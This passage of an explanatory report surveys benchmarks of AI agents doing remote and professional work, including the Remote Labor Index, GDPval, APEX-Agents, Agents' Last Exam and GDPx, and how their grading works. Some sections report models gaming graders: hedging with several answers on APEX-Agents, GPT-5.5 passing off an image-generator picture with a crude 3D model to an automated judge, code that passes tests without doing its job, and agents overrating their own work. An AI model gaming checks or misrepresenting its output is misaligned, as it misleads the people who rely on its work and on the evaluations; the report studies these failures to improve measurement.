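The Center for AI Safety says this progress took less than eight months, counting from the launch. But Manus produced the vast majority of its work in June 2025, four months before the score came out, so the improvement took about a year, which is still very fast. Newer models haven't always done better. Gemini 3 Pro scores 1.25% on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, below several older systems.

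Many reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464* and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They took the number from the first version of the Center's announcement, which Human Progress still quotes. When the US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026, the evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects, of which the model had completed 35 successfully. If it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, still much higher than any other model. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, so there's no obvious reason to think the partial score was too high.

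The government then lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. By the end of the month, *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) gave the figure as 15.8%, which matches 38 successes out of 240. Most likely, Fable 5 had attempted the other 22 projects and passed three. If so, it may not have been quite the same system by then, because RANE (2026) reports that after its return Fable 5 would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8. The difference between the two figures is small in any case, and 15.8% is the better one to use because it seems to cover the whole set.

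Chance could shift the scores by more than those three-tenths of a point. Scale Labs doesn't publish confidence intervals, but a standard calculation that treats the projects as a random sample gives a 95% range of roughly 12% to 21% for Fable 5, and 1% to 5% for Manus at launch. The rise is therefore much too big to be luck, but the ranking at launch could easily have been, since only one project separated the third-placed model from GPT-5.

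Reviewer mistakes could also have affected the early scores. Two of the index's authors rechecked 50 projects and found no case where reviewers had unfairly rejected the AI's work. With a sample of 50, the error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, more than double the top score at the time.

Fable 5 is the newest model with a published score. There isn't one yet for Fable 5.2, which Mollick tried out in November.

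### How much of the rise came from the setup

The evaluators changed the test conditions between the first and last rows of the table. By July 2026 they were doing far more elicitation, which is the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance in a test, including the scaffold, budget and time it is given.

At launch, agents that worked through a screen had a default session of one hour, and each project had a spending cap of $30. Most agents spent far less than the cap, and producing a deliverable cost $2.34 on average. They stopped early, apparently treating work that no client would pay for as finished.

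For the July results, each project could run for up to 24 hours, with a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because Anthropic charges more for it. The agents worked on a full Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D modelling and Audacity for sound, and could use a powerful graphics chip when a project needed one. The evaluators also switched to Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, and modified them so they could see the screen, click and type.

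The Center also added a critic, a separate agent that checks the work once the first agent judges it finished. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares everything with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work, and the two repeat the process until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center added the critic because agents overrate their own work, and it found that extra spending produced better results with the critic in place.

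These changes would have been useful in 2025. A critic that opens the files should detect an empty folder or an 8-second video, and more time would have helped agents finish incomplete work. But a project without those faults must still compare well with the professional's version, and many complete deliverables failed because they looked amateurish.

The Center gives no figure for how much the new setup added by itself, but the published scores allow a rough guess. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in the July setup, so most of the 7.5-point gap between them is probably due to the model, although Fable 5 had the larger budget. That gap is a bit more than half of the total rise of 13.3 points. The remaining 5.8 points, from Manus to Opus 4.8, come from both better models and better conditions.

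This split could still give the model too much credit. Criticism only helps an agent that can act on it, so the new setup may have helped Fable 5 more than Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 might have scored well below 15.8% with a one-hour session and no critic. Running an old model in the new setup, or Fable 5 in the old one, would largely settle this. The closest available evidence is GPT-5's two scores at launch. Changing the scaffold doubled its rate, but only from two projects to four.

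The July scores are still fair, because someone who wanted a ring designed by AI would use the best setup available. They are a better guide to what AI can do than the launch scores, which were probably too low. Attempts that cost $2.34 each were also weak evidence for Scale AI's argument at launch that the 97.5% failure rate gave no support to fears of imminent, widespread automation.

The automation rate ignores price, which becomes a concern with bigger budgets. An AI that spent $120 on a job for which a freelancer charged $80 would still get full credit. Mazeika and colleagues measure price separately, using what they call autoflation. They add up what all the projects would cost if a buyer always chose the cheapest acceptable option, human or AI, and calculate how far that total falls below the human price. An AI that does a $200 project acceptably for $5 saves $195, while one whose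 work is unacceptable or costs more than the freelancer's saves nothing. This is closer to how an employer would see it, though it leaves out the cost of checking the AI's work.

### Scoring in dollars, and with human help

*SWE-Lancer* (2025), an earlier benchmark, relied more heavily on price. Samuel Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI collected 1,488 software jobs, worth $1 million in total, that the company Expensify had posted on Upwork. They ranged from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 new feature. Expensify could raise its offer when nobody solved a problem, so the price roughly indicates how hard each job was.

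A model earned the full price of a coding job if its code passed tests that imitate someone using the app, and nothing if it didn't. In other jobs the model acted as the manager and chose between several freelancers' proposals, earning the money if it picked the same one as the real manager. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000 of the $1 million. It solved 26.2% of the coding jobs in a public subset. A year later, in February 2026, OpenAI reported 81.4% on that subset for GPT-5.3-Codex, although by then OpenAI had started leaving out some jobs that wouldn't run on its systems.

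No AI had yet scored above 4.2% on the Remote Labor Index, so how well AI does freelance work depends greatly on the kind of work. Coding suits current models unusually well, and they can run their own code to see whether it works. The SWE-Lancer jobs came from a single company's public code, so later models may also have seen some of the solutions in training.

Both benchmarks have the AI work alone, whereas a real client can look at a draft and ask for changes. Upwork's UpBench (2025) includes this feedback. It uses 322 completed jobs from the site, all fairly simple so that an AI had some chance of finishing them. An experienced freelancer breaks each job down into specific requirements, checks the AI's attempt against them and writes comments, and the AI tries again. Upwork reported that Claude Sonnet 4 completed 64% of the data science and analytics jobs alone, and 93% after feedback.

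This suggests that a one-shot test fails some AIs that could have produced acceptable work after one round of comments. But the quality of the comments depends on who writes them. An expert can say exactly what's wrong with the prongs on a ring, while the client may only be able to say that it looks cheap. The expert's time also costs money, and if the expert is a freelancer who could have done the job, the AI has replaced only part of that freelancer's work.

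In Tendem, a service from the data company Toloka, AI does the routine parts of a job, and human experts step in when it gets stuck and check the result. On 94 tasks, Toloka compared Tendem with AI agents working alone and with freelancers hired on Upwork. It reported that Tendem produced higher-quality work than either, and delivered it faster than the freelancers at a similar cost. These results should be treated with some caution because Toloka was testing its own product. The more basic problem for anyone interested in drop-in workers is that a good score for AI and experts together doesn't show how much the AI contributed. To show that, Toloka would need to report how many hours the experts worked and how many hours a freelancer would have needed without any AI.

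### How far the projects stand in for remote jobs

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asks what happens to online employment when the Remote Labor Index reaches 80%. The answer depends partly on whether clients still want the work, which OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* examines using Upwork's data. It also depends on how much of online work the index's 240 projects represent.

The projects lean heavily towards visual and audio work. About half of the 23 categories are kinds of design, art, video or audio. Mazeika and colleagues chose this breadth deliberately, because earlier benchmarks concentrated on software, research and writing, where AI was already strong. They show that their mix is closer to Upwork's than those benchmarks were, but they classified only the names of Upwork's categories and did not count the jobs in each. They acknowledge that the actual jobs on Upwork lean more towards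 software.

Most people who work remotely for an employer don't make animations or design rings. Being bad at 3D modelling greatly lowers a model's score on the index but wouldn't matter in the analyst's job. The same applies to transcribing music, which the Center for AI Safety lists among tasks that are quick for a professional but beyond current models. Such tasks are one reason AI's success rate on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer. So 15.8% may well be too low for office work built on text, code and spreadsheets.

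In another respect, the index favors AI, because the team made sure that every brief and folder contained everything needed to finish the project. One project, for instance, is to build an interactive dashboard about happiness in different countries, using only the data in a spreadsheet supplied with the brief. The furniture company's analyst also builds things from spreadsheets, but first has to find out that sales and finance mean different things by "new customers", because no one has included that information with the files.

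A freelancer needs little of this company context because the client supplies most of it before the work starts. Someone at the client's firm has already noticed a problem, decided what would solve it, found the right files and written it all down. That person is often an employee doing a remote job. If an AI takes over the freelancer's part, the employee still has to do the rest.

Mazeika and colleagues ran into the same difference when they sorted their projects. They decided against O*NET because it describes the broad, continuing responsibilities of people in long-term jobs. Upwork's categories worked better because they describe pieces of work that a client can order separately.

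The authors are still fairly ambitious about what a high score would mean. Calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but couldn't do the jobs those people moved on to. The authors argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having been tuned to the test, would probably have general abilities like a person's, and could therefore learn new jobs as they appeared. That seems plausible for an AI that really could do all remote work. They claim less for the index itself, and accept that a system could score 100% and still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out.

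## Task suites drawn from occupations

Researchers can also start from a list of occupations, ask experienced people in each one to write tasks typical of their job, and give those tasks to an AI. This lets the researchers decide in advance how much of the test should go to finance, law or administration, whereas a test built from freelance projects can only cover the kinds of work that people hand to freelancers.

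### How OpenAI built GDPval

The best-known suite of this kind is GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025. The name comes from GDP, the total value of what a country produces, which OpenAI used to choose the work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe the steps:

1. They took every sector that contributes more than 5% of US GDP, which gave them nine.
2. Within each sector they looked for the five mostly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages. To decide what was digital, they had the model GPT-4o label every task that O*NET lists for an occupation, and kept the occupation if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, counting important and frequent tasks for more. They ended up with 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.
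3. They recruited professionals with at least four years in the occupation (the average was 14) to write tasks based on their own work. The writers matched each task to O*NET's list, so that the set would cover most of what the occupation involves.
4. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times, and the writers revised it. The full set has 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

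Each task has a request, often some files, and the professional's own finished work. In one example that Brand and Burnham summarise, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The manager gets a spreadsheet of prices, looks up World Health Organization standards online, and delivers an Excel file. The average task takes a professional seven hours, and the longest take several weeks.

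To test a model, OpenAI gives it the same request and files the human received. An expert in the occupation then ranks the two pieces of work without being told which is the model's. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers the model's work or sees no difference. In the first round, each model attempted each of the 220 published tasks three times, and three experts judged each attempt. The experts could sometimes have guessed which work came from an AI, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and the output of xAI's Grok occasionally included the model's name.

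The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which experts judge a model's work to be at least as good as a professional's, not the share of tasks the model can do. Suppose a model and a professional are equally good, and experts see no difference in 14% of comparisons. Each side then wins 43%, so the model's win-or-tie rate is 57%. A second professional of the same standard would also score 57%, but that wouldn't mean they were unable to do the other 43% of the tasks. A model can also produce a usable quote and lose the comparison because the human's was better laid out.

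### GDPval's scores since 2025

In September 2025 the models were still slightly behind the professionals. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, 47.6%, and did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), so experts preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred the human's. In May, Every put the leading models at about 85%.

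Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and check tasks for AI developers, runs 213 of the published tasks itself. Its *APEX Benchmarks* gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 88.3%. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* explains that this is an average mark from an automated judge, with no experts choosing between a model's work and a person's, so it is not comparable with the May figure, which was three points lower.

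Mercor also runs an extended version with 132 new tasks. Five leading models score between 85.9% and 88.3% on the published tasks and between 68.7% and 76.4% on the extended version. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest score of the five on the published tasks but the highest on the extended version. Scores may be lower on the extended version because the new tasks are harder, or because developers have tuned their models, deliberately or not, to the published tasks, which have been public for more than a year. Either way, the published tasks no longer separate the leading models very well.

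Brand and Burnham also judge that about 5% of the tasks have become easier over time. One task is to write an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future, but a model tested now can look up what happened.

GDPval deliberately leaves out office tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge, personal information, a company's own software, or communication with other people. Patwardhan and colleagues also put all the necessary context in the request, and found that models did worse with some of it removed.

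### APEX-Agents and the untidy office

In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) at Mercor restore some of the mess of real work. They chose only three jobs: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. Before writing any tasks, they put professionals into teams, gave them roles such as partner or associate, and had them carry out a project over five to ten days while another expert played the client. In one project, a team of consultants helped a wellness company decide which foreign markets to enter. The team's emails, messages, drafts and spreadsheets then became the "world" in which an agent has to work. The original version has 33 worlds with an average of 166 files each, many of them irrelevant to any given task.

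The experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can do only by finding the right material in those files. One of the shortest is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using a share price from a valuation model and earnings from a specific set of annual accounts. Most tasks end in a message, and only 12% end in a file. The experts estimated that a professional would need 1.8 hours per task on average. This was probably a bit too high, since other experts who tried 96 of the tasks took an average of 1.4 hours, compared with an estimate of 1.7 for those tasks.

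An automated judge checks the answer against a rubric with about four requirements on average, and the agent passes only if the answer meets all of them. The task writers had also made their tasks harder after testing them on leading models. Partly as a result, the best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, scored only 24.0%. Brand and Burnham reported a top score of 30% in February, and by June Gemini 3.5 Flash had reached 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). In November Mercor reported 84.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 80.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

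Mercor changed the test between June and November, so not all of the rise from 24% to 84.2% is progress. In July it noticed that some models were giving several different answers to questions with only one correct answer. The judge checked only whether the correct answer was included, so models could get credit for hedging. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised set of 240 tasks, in which a hedged answer gets no credit and the files always contain enough information to settle on one answer. The stricter judging lowered some scores, but the clearer tasks raised them by more. The best model in September, Fable 5.1, passed 68.6% of the revised tasks. The rise from 68.6% to 84.2% took place over about ten weeks on the same version of the test, so it is better evidence of progress than the whole rise from 24%.

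The revised tasks also test whether models look for information they haven't been given, as any new employee needs to do. Bennett and colleagues put some of the preferences in old emails, spreadsheets and other documents rather than in the request, and told the models that they might find useful information there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93% of its attempts. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, although their results improved a lot when they did. The search is similar to the analyst's search through old messages to see how finance counts new customers. It's still easier than the analyst's job, because the answer is always somewhere in the files, whereas nobody had written down the new return code.

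### Agents' Last Exam

In *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a group led by the computer scientist Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to cover many more occupations with harder tasks. The group again started from O*NET and the US government's classification of occupations. They grouped occupations that use similar software and dropped those whose main work isn't digital, which left 55 fields. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already finished, which had taken days or weeks. By June 2026 the suite had 1,490 tasks, including some still awaiting a final check. The team published only about a tenth of them, so that developers couldn't tune their models to the rest.

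Programs do most of the grading by comparing an agent's output with a hidden reference. This is cheaper than paying experts, but it restricts what can be a task. The team would accept a request to rebuild a particular existing game, since a program can check the maps and characters against the original, but would turn down a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because a program would have nothing to compare the result with. This rules out a lot of work in which the hard part is deciding what to make. The manager's request for "something on whether the discounts are working" wouldn't qualify until somebody had specified what to produce.

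Sun and colleagues report results for the published tasks in three tiers. Near-Term has 67 tasks that current agents can at least partly complete, Full-Spectrum has 55 that cover every field, and Last-Exam has the 38 hardest. In June, the best combination of model and agent software overall was GPT-5.5 in Codex. It fully completed 38.1% of the Near-Term tasks, 22.7% of the Full-Spectrum tasks and none of the Last-Exam tasks, or 24.0% overall. Most of the other combinations also scored zero on Last-Exam, and none completed more than one task (2.6%).

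The zero partly reflects how the tasks were sorted, since the team describes the tier as the hardest workflows, on which most agents fail. But the agents weren't close to succeeding, as no combination scored above 12.8% on those tasks even with credit for partial success. Lack of time doesn't explain the low scores, because only 3.8% of runs across the suite hit the five-hour limit. About three quarters of the Claude Opus 4.7 failures the team examined came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agent often wrote a quick script where a professional would have used specialist software, which the team attributes to a lack of knowledge about the field.

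Scores have risen quickly since. In July, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had fully completed 30.6% of the tasks. An archived leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, later listed Opus 5.5 at 38.2%. The current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, uses a revised set of 122 public tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 45.9%, or 77.4% with partial credit.

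Neither leaderboard lists scores by tier, so it isn't clear whether the score on the hardest tier is still zero. Opus 5.5's 38.2% is about 56 of the 147 tasks, and it could have passed that many without passing any of the 38 hardest.

### GDPx and the case against sampling the whole economy

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, thinks GDPval and Agents' Last Exam both chose their tasks the wrong way. The firm's *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) argues that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from the few sectors where the most capable models are worth their high price. It concludes that a test of the newest models should concentrate on those sectors and ignore shares of GDP and lists of occupations.

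GDPx covers 11 areas, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law, finance, trading and AI research. It omits government, real estate and insurance by design. Fourteen specialist companies helped write its 206 tasks. At launch, the best model, Opus 5.5, scored 12%, and almost every model scored zero in law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that later that month GPT-6.2 Astra reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 reached 16.4%. Some of these scores understate what the models can do, because safety filters stop them from attempting certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as intended).

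The argument makes sense for an investor who wants to know where expensive models will pay off first. It's less useful for estimating how many remote jobs AI could do, since most remote workers don't design chips, and insurance companies employ many people who work at computers. GDPval is closer to what that estimate needs, but it isn't a weighted sample of jobs either, because it has 30 tasks for every occupation, however many people work in it. To turn its results into a share of remote work, someone would have to weight each occupation's score by its hours or wages, then estimate how much of each job the tasks leave out.

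### Why the same model scores 84% and 11%

| Suite | Source of tasks | Human time | Information supplied | Top score now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Written by professionals in 44 occupations, from their own work | 7 hours on average | Only what the task needs | About 85% wins or ties (May 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Written by bankers, consultants and lawyers, around invented projects | Under 2 hours on average | Far more than the task needs, in cluttered files | 84.2% fully correct |
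| Agents' Last Exam | Finished projects from experts in 55 fields | Days or weeks for the original project | A description, input files and professional software | 45.9% fully correct |
| GDPx | Written with 14 specialist companies, in 11 areas | – | – | 19.3% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows appears even within a single model's scores. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 84.2% on APEX-Agents, 45.9% on Agents' Last Exam and 10.9% on GDPx.

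Much of the difference in scores comes from how hard the writers meant the tasks to be. OpenAI wanted typical work, so a model that does typical work well scores high. Kan and colleagues discuss the difficulty of writing tasks that current models solve less than 20% of the time, and a benchmark built with that aim will start with low scores however good the models are. Scores on APEX-Agents also started low, because its writers had made the tasks harder for the models of late 2025, and are now near the top of the scale. A suite's age therefore strongly affects its scores. A new model may get 80% on a test from January and 15% on one from November, and neither number is the share of professional work it can do.

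Scores also depend on the rule for passing. On GDPval, a model can win with flawed work if the professional's work has worse flaws. On APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam, a model fails a task if it misses one requirement. If a model meets each requirement 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will fully pass a task with four requirements 66% of the time (0.9⁴), but a task with 20 requirements only 12% of the time. Real mistakes tend to cluster, which makes the drop smaller, but it can still be large. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on Agents' Last Exam falls from 77.4% to 45.9% when partial credit is removed. GDPx also uses all-or-nothing grading by default in law and finance, which helps explain the zeros.

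An employer might reasonably want either partial credit or all-or-nothing scoring, depending on the task. A sales report with one clumsy chart is still useful, but a contract with one wrong clause may be worse than no contract. With all-or-nothing scoring, it's important to know how often people pass, because a competent lawyer who overlooks one point in 20 would also fail. A model's 12% pass rate would mean something very different if people passed 30% of the time than if they passed 95% of the time.

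In February, the best models scored 74% on GDPval and 30% on APEX-Agents, even though GDPval's tasks take a professional several times as long. Searching through irrelevant material and meeting every requirement seem to have been harder for the models than producing a day's work from a clear brief.

### How much work the benchmarks cover

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about occupations that nobody had tested. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. They sampled tasks from each of the larger benchmarks and had GPT-5 match each task to O*NET's families of occupations and to a list of 41 skills based on O*NET's work activities. Two people checked 90 of these matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

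Together the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the areas of work and 85.4% of the skills. GDPval had the best coverage of any single benchmark, at 47.8% of the areas and 58.5% of the skills. The percentages for areas of work seem to be shares of O*NET's 23 job families, because every one in the study's results matches a whole number of families: 56.5% is 13 of them, and GDPval's 47.8% is 11. A summary of the study, *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, describes the 56.5% as a share of all work activities, but the share of individual activities that benchmarks test must be much lower, because a family seems to count as covered if even one task falls into it.

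However, the 23 families include physical work such as manufacturing, which a test of remote workers can ignore. For remote work, the distribution of tasks is more worrying than the 56.5%. Wang and colleagues found that most of the effort goes into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that management is 88% digital and legal work 70%, but these get only 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark tasks. Among skills, benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and hardly touch interaction with other people. Wang and colleagues think researchers pick work that is easy to describe and easy to check, unlike the analyst's Wednesday dispute over definitions.

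Agents' Last Exam was partly meant to fix this. Sun and colleagues report that it covers all 55 fields on their list, against 16 for GDPval and 14 for the Remote Labor Index, and that 13 of those fields appear in none of the 16 major benchmarks they compared. They drew up the list before collecting tasks to fill it, so full coverage was nearly guaranteed. But the current public set has 19 tasks in business and finance and only two in law and two in education and information, which is far too few to tell whether an AI could work as a lawyer or a librarian.

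### Delegation or replacement

In February, Brand and Burnham reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents for the research group Epoch AI. They think that if AI eventually got nearly every task in these benchmarks right, workers would delegate far more but keep their jobs. All three benchmarks use one-shot tasks with clear briefs, isolated from the wider context of the business, such as its policies and strategy. An employee who delegated every task of this kind would still have to plan the work, write the briefs and check the results. Coding agents have already changed programmers' work in this way, and Brand and Burnham expect other digital professions to follow.

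For the survey behind APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 finance professionals, consultants and lawyers how they spend their time. Core activities, the professional work on which the tasks are modelled, took up 47%. The rest went on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. As a rough estimate, if an AI did all the core work instantly, and nobody had to brief it or check it, the other 53% would remain, so each person could handle at most about 1.9 times as much work (1 divided by 0.53). A firm with a fixed amount of work might then keep far fewer people, but it would still need some of them, and a system that could do only the core work wouldn't be a drop-in worker.

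This estimate could be too high or too low. Briefing the AI and checking its work take time, which reduces the gain. But AI can also write emails and fill in forms, which increases it. If one AI did a whole team's work, the meetings held only because several people share that work would disappear too.

The scores still have value despite these limits, and Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. A model that can prepare a better quote than an account manager saves that manager time, even if a person still has to find the client. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that experts could save time and money by trying a model first and doing the task themselves if the result wasn't good enough, and the models they tested were much weaker than today's. Scores have also risen on all four suites, which differ in tasks, grading and authors. Tuning to a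 single test wouldn't produce that pattern, although developers may well be training their models on office work in general.

The weak point in this reply is that nobody has established the expected link between scores and usefulness by comparing scores with results inside firms. Sun and colleagues built Agents' Last Exam because they thought high scores on other benchmarks had not led to much real use in many professions. They hope that success on harder and more realistic tasks will. But these tasks still come with a complete brief, so Brand and Burnham's objection applies to them as well.

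Their view is easier to test now than when they published it, because the best score on APEX-Agents has risen from 30% to more than 80%. If they are right, bankers, consultants and lawyers who use the newest models should be spending more of their week briefing AI and checking its work, but their employers should still need people in those jobs.

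## Deciding whether the work is acceptable

When the junior analyst sends round the Monday report, the manager either uses it or sends it back. Researchers have to turn that kind of decision into a score. They have four main ways of doing so, and the same report could do well on one and badly on another:

- Automated tests: a program compares the report's totals with known figures. This is cheap and gives the same result every time, but a report with the right totals passes even if it blames the extra returns on faulty desks.
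- A rubric: a person or an AI model checks the report against a list of separate requirements, such as "breaks returns down by region". The list can include the explanation and the layout, but it misses whatever its writer didn't think of.
- Side-by-side comparison: a judge sees the AI's report next to a person's and picks the better one. Judges can respond to qualities that nobody listed, but one report can win when both are usable, or when neither is.
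- Acceptance: someone who would use the report decides whether to take it. This is closest to what an employer does, but it is slow, and the result depends on who decides.

Some benchmarks combine these methods. The Remote Labor Index, for example, uses both side-by-side comparison and acceptance. In early trials, Mazeika and colleagues used a rubric for each project and found that design-heavy work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

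### How a 97% average can mean 54%

Suppose a deliverable has to meet 20 requirements, and an AI meets each one 97% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score will be 97%, but only about 54% of its deliverables will meet all 20 requirements (0.97²⁰). Somebody has to find and fix at least one fault in each of the rest, and they can't tell from the average which deliverables those are.

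Partial credit can hide progress as well as failure. To get 90% of its deliverables fully right, the AI would have to meet each requirement about 99.5% of the time. An improvement from 97% to 99.5% looks trivial on a leaderboard of average scores, but it would cut the share of faulty deliverables from 46% to 10%.

All-or-nothing grading has the opposite fault, because it treats a clumsy chart like a wrong total. One remedy is to separate the requirements that would make someone reject the work from those that wouldn't. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark that does this, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, wrote 150 tasks and marked some requirements for each as "blockers". A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes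 them all gets a weighted score for everything it does well.

In one task, the AI had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the others. Users would see the same text, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if somebody later changed where warnings go, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this fault a blocker. A spreadsheet with a typed-in number where there should be a formula has the same kind of fault, because its forecast will be wrong once the inputs change.

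Opus 4.8 scored highest in June, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition has since moved its leaderboard to a new version.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that open-source contributors often write tests to check one specific change, and these can reject a different solution that works just as well. Cognition tries to catch both kinds of error before it uses a task. The task's author first tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, as a lazy programmer might, then writes a good solution in an unusual way to check that it isn't rejected. This is a sensible precaution for any rubric, though Cognition sells a coding agent and is grading its suppliers and competitors.

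### Code that passes its tests

The best evidence on the gap between passing a test and doing acceptable work comes from software, because open-source projects have both tests and people who decide whether to "merge" a change, or accept it into the project's main version.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small first study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests that the projects' developers had written. METR staff read 15 of its solutions closely and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of those four did not do its main job correctly, three had poor documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own.

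These solutions still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the ones that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took per issue. However, four is a tiny sample, and METR's staff were judging code for other people's projects by comparing it with the human version.

The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was a much stronger study. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change. METR paid four maintainers of three well-known projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to issues in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked for faulty tasks. The solutions came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

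Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. Some rejected code was only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem. According to Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, the length of task at which models succeed half the time falls from 50 minutes to 8 when the standard is a maintainer's approval instead of a passed test.

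It's less clear whether the gap is growing. The merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero. METR also thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems, since the models had one attempt and nobody told them what the maintainers disliked.

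### An automated judge and a fake bathroom

Human reviewers are expensive, so researchers would like AI models to do the grading. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both deliverables in the relevant software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center tuned it on four older models, setting a single cut-off so that the judge's overall acceptance rate roughly matched that of human reviewers. It then tested the judge on two newer models.

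| Models graded | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models, used for tuning | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models fairly well. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it put both new models well above the older ones. But it greatly understated the difference between the two new models. People accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's work than of GPT-5.5's, while the judge accepted only 5% more.

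In one example, a client supplied a scanned floor plan, photos and measurements, and asked for work that included photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A professional would build a 3D model of the room and render the pictures from it. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator. GPT-5.5 also delivered a 3D model, which was a crude, misshapen block with no surface textures.

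Anyone who looked only at the picture would be impressed. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the room's shape to discover the fake, and AI models are still bad at using that kind of software, so the judge has the same weakness as the AI it is grading. The Center found the overestimate only on the newer models, probably because older ones failed more visibly, such as by handing in an empty folder. The tuning may also have been too loose, because if people accept only one deliverable in 30, a judge can match that rate while accepting the wrong ones.

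OpenAI trained an automated grader for GDPval's comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it agreed with an expert 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner, they counted it as half an agreement. The five-point gap is larger than it seems because two judges tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so the grader got about three quarters of the way from chance to the experts' level.

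The grader did worse on strong OpenAI models than on other companies' models. It was based on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models tend to prefer their own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably. For instance, it had no internet access and could run only one programming language.

An automated judge that agreed with experts fairly often on single comparisons could still exaggerate how much work AI can do, as the Center's judge did. Random disagreements between experts mostly cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but a judge that is consistently too lenient will give too high an average however much work it grades. The danger is probably smaller on tests like APEX-Agents, where most answers are short messages that a judge can compare with a known result.

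### Two research papers and the people who knew the question

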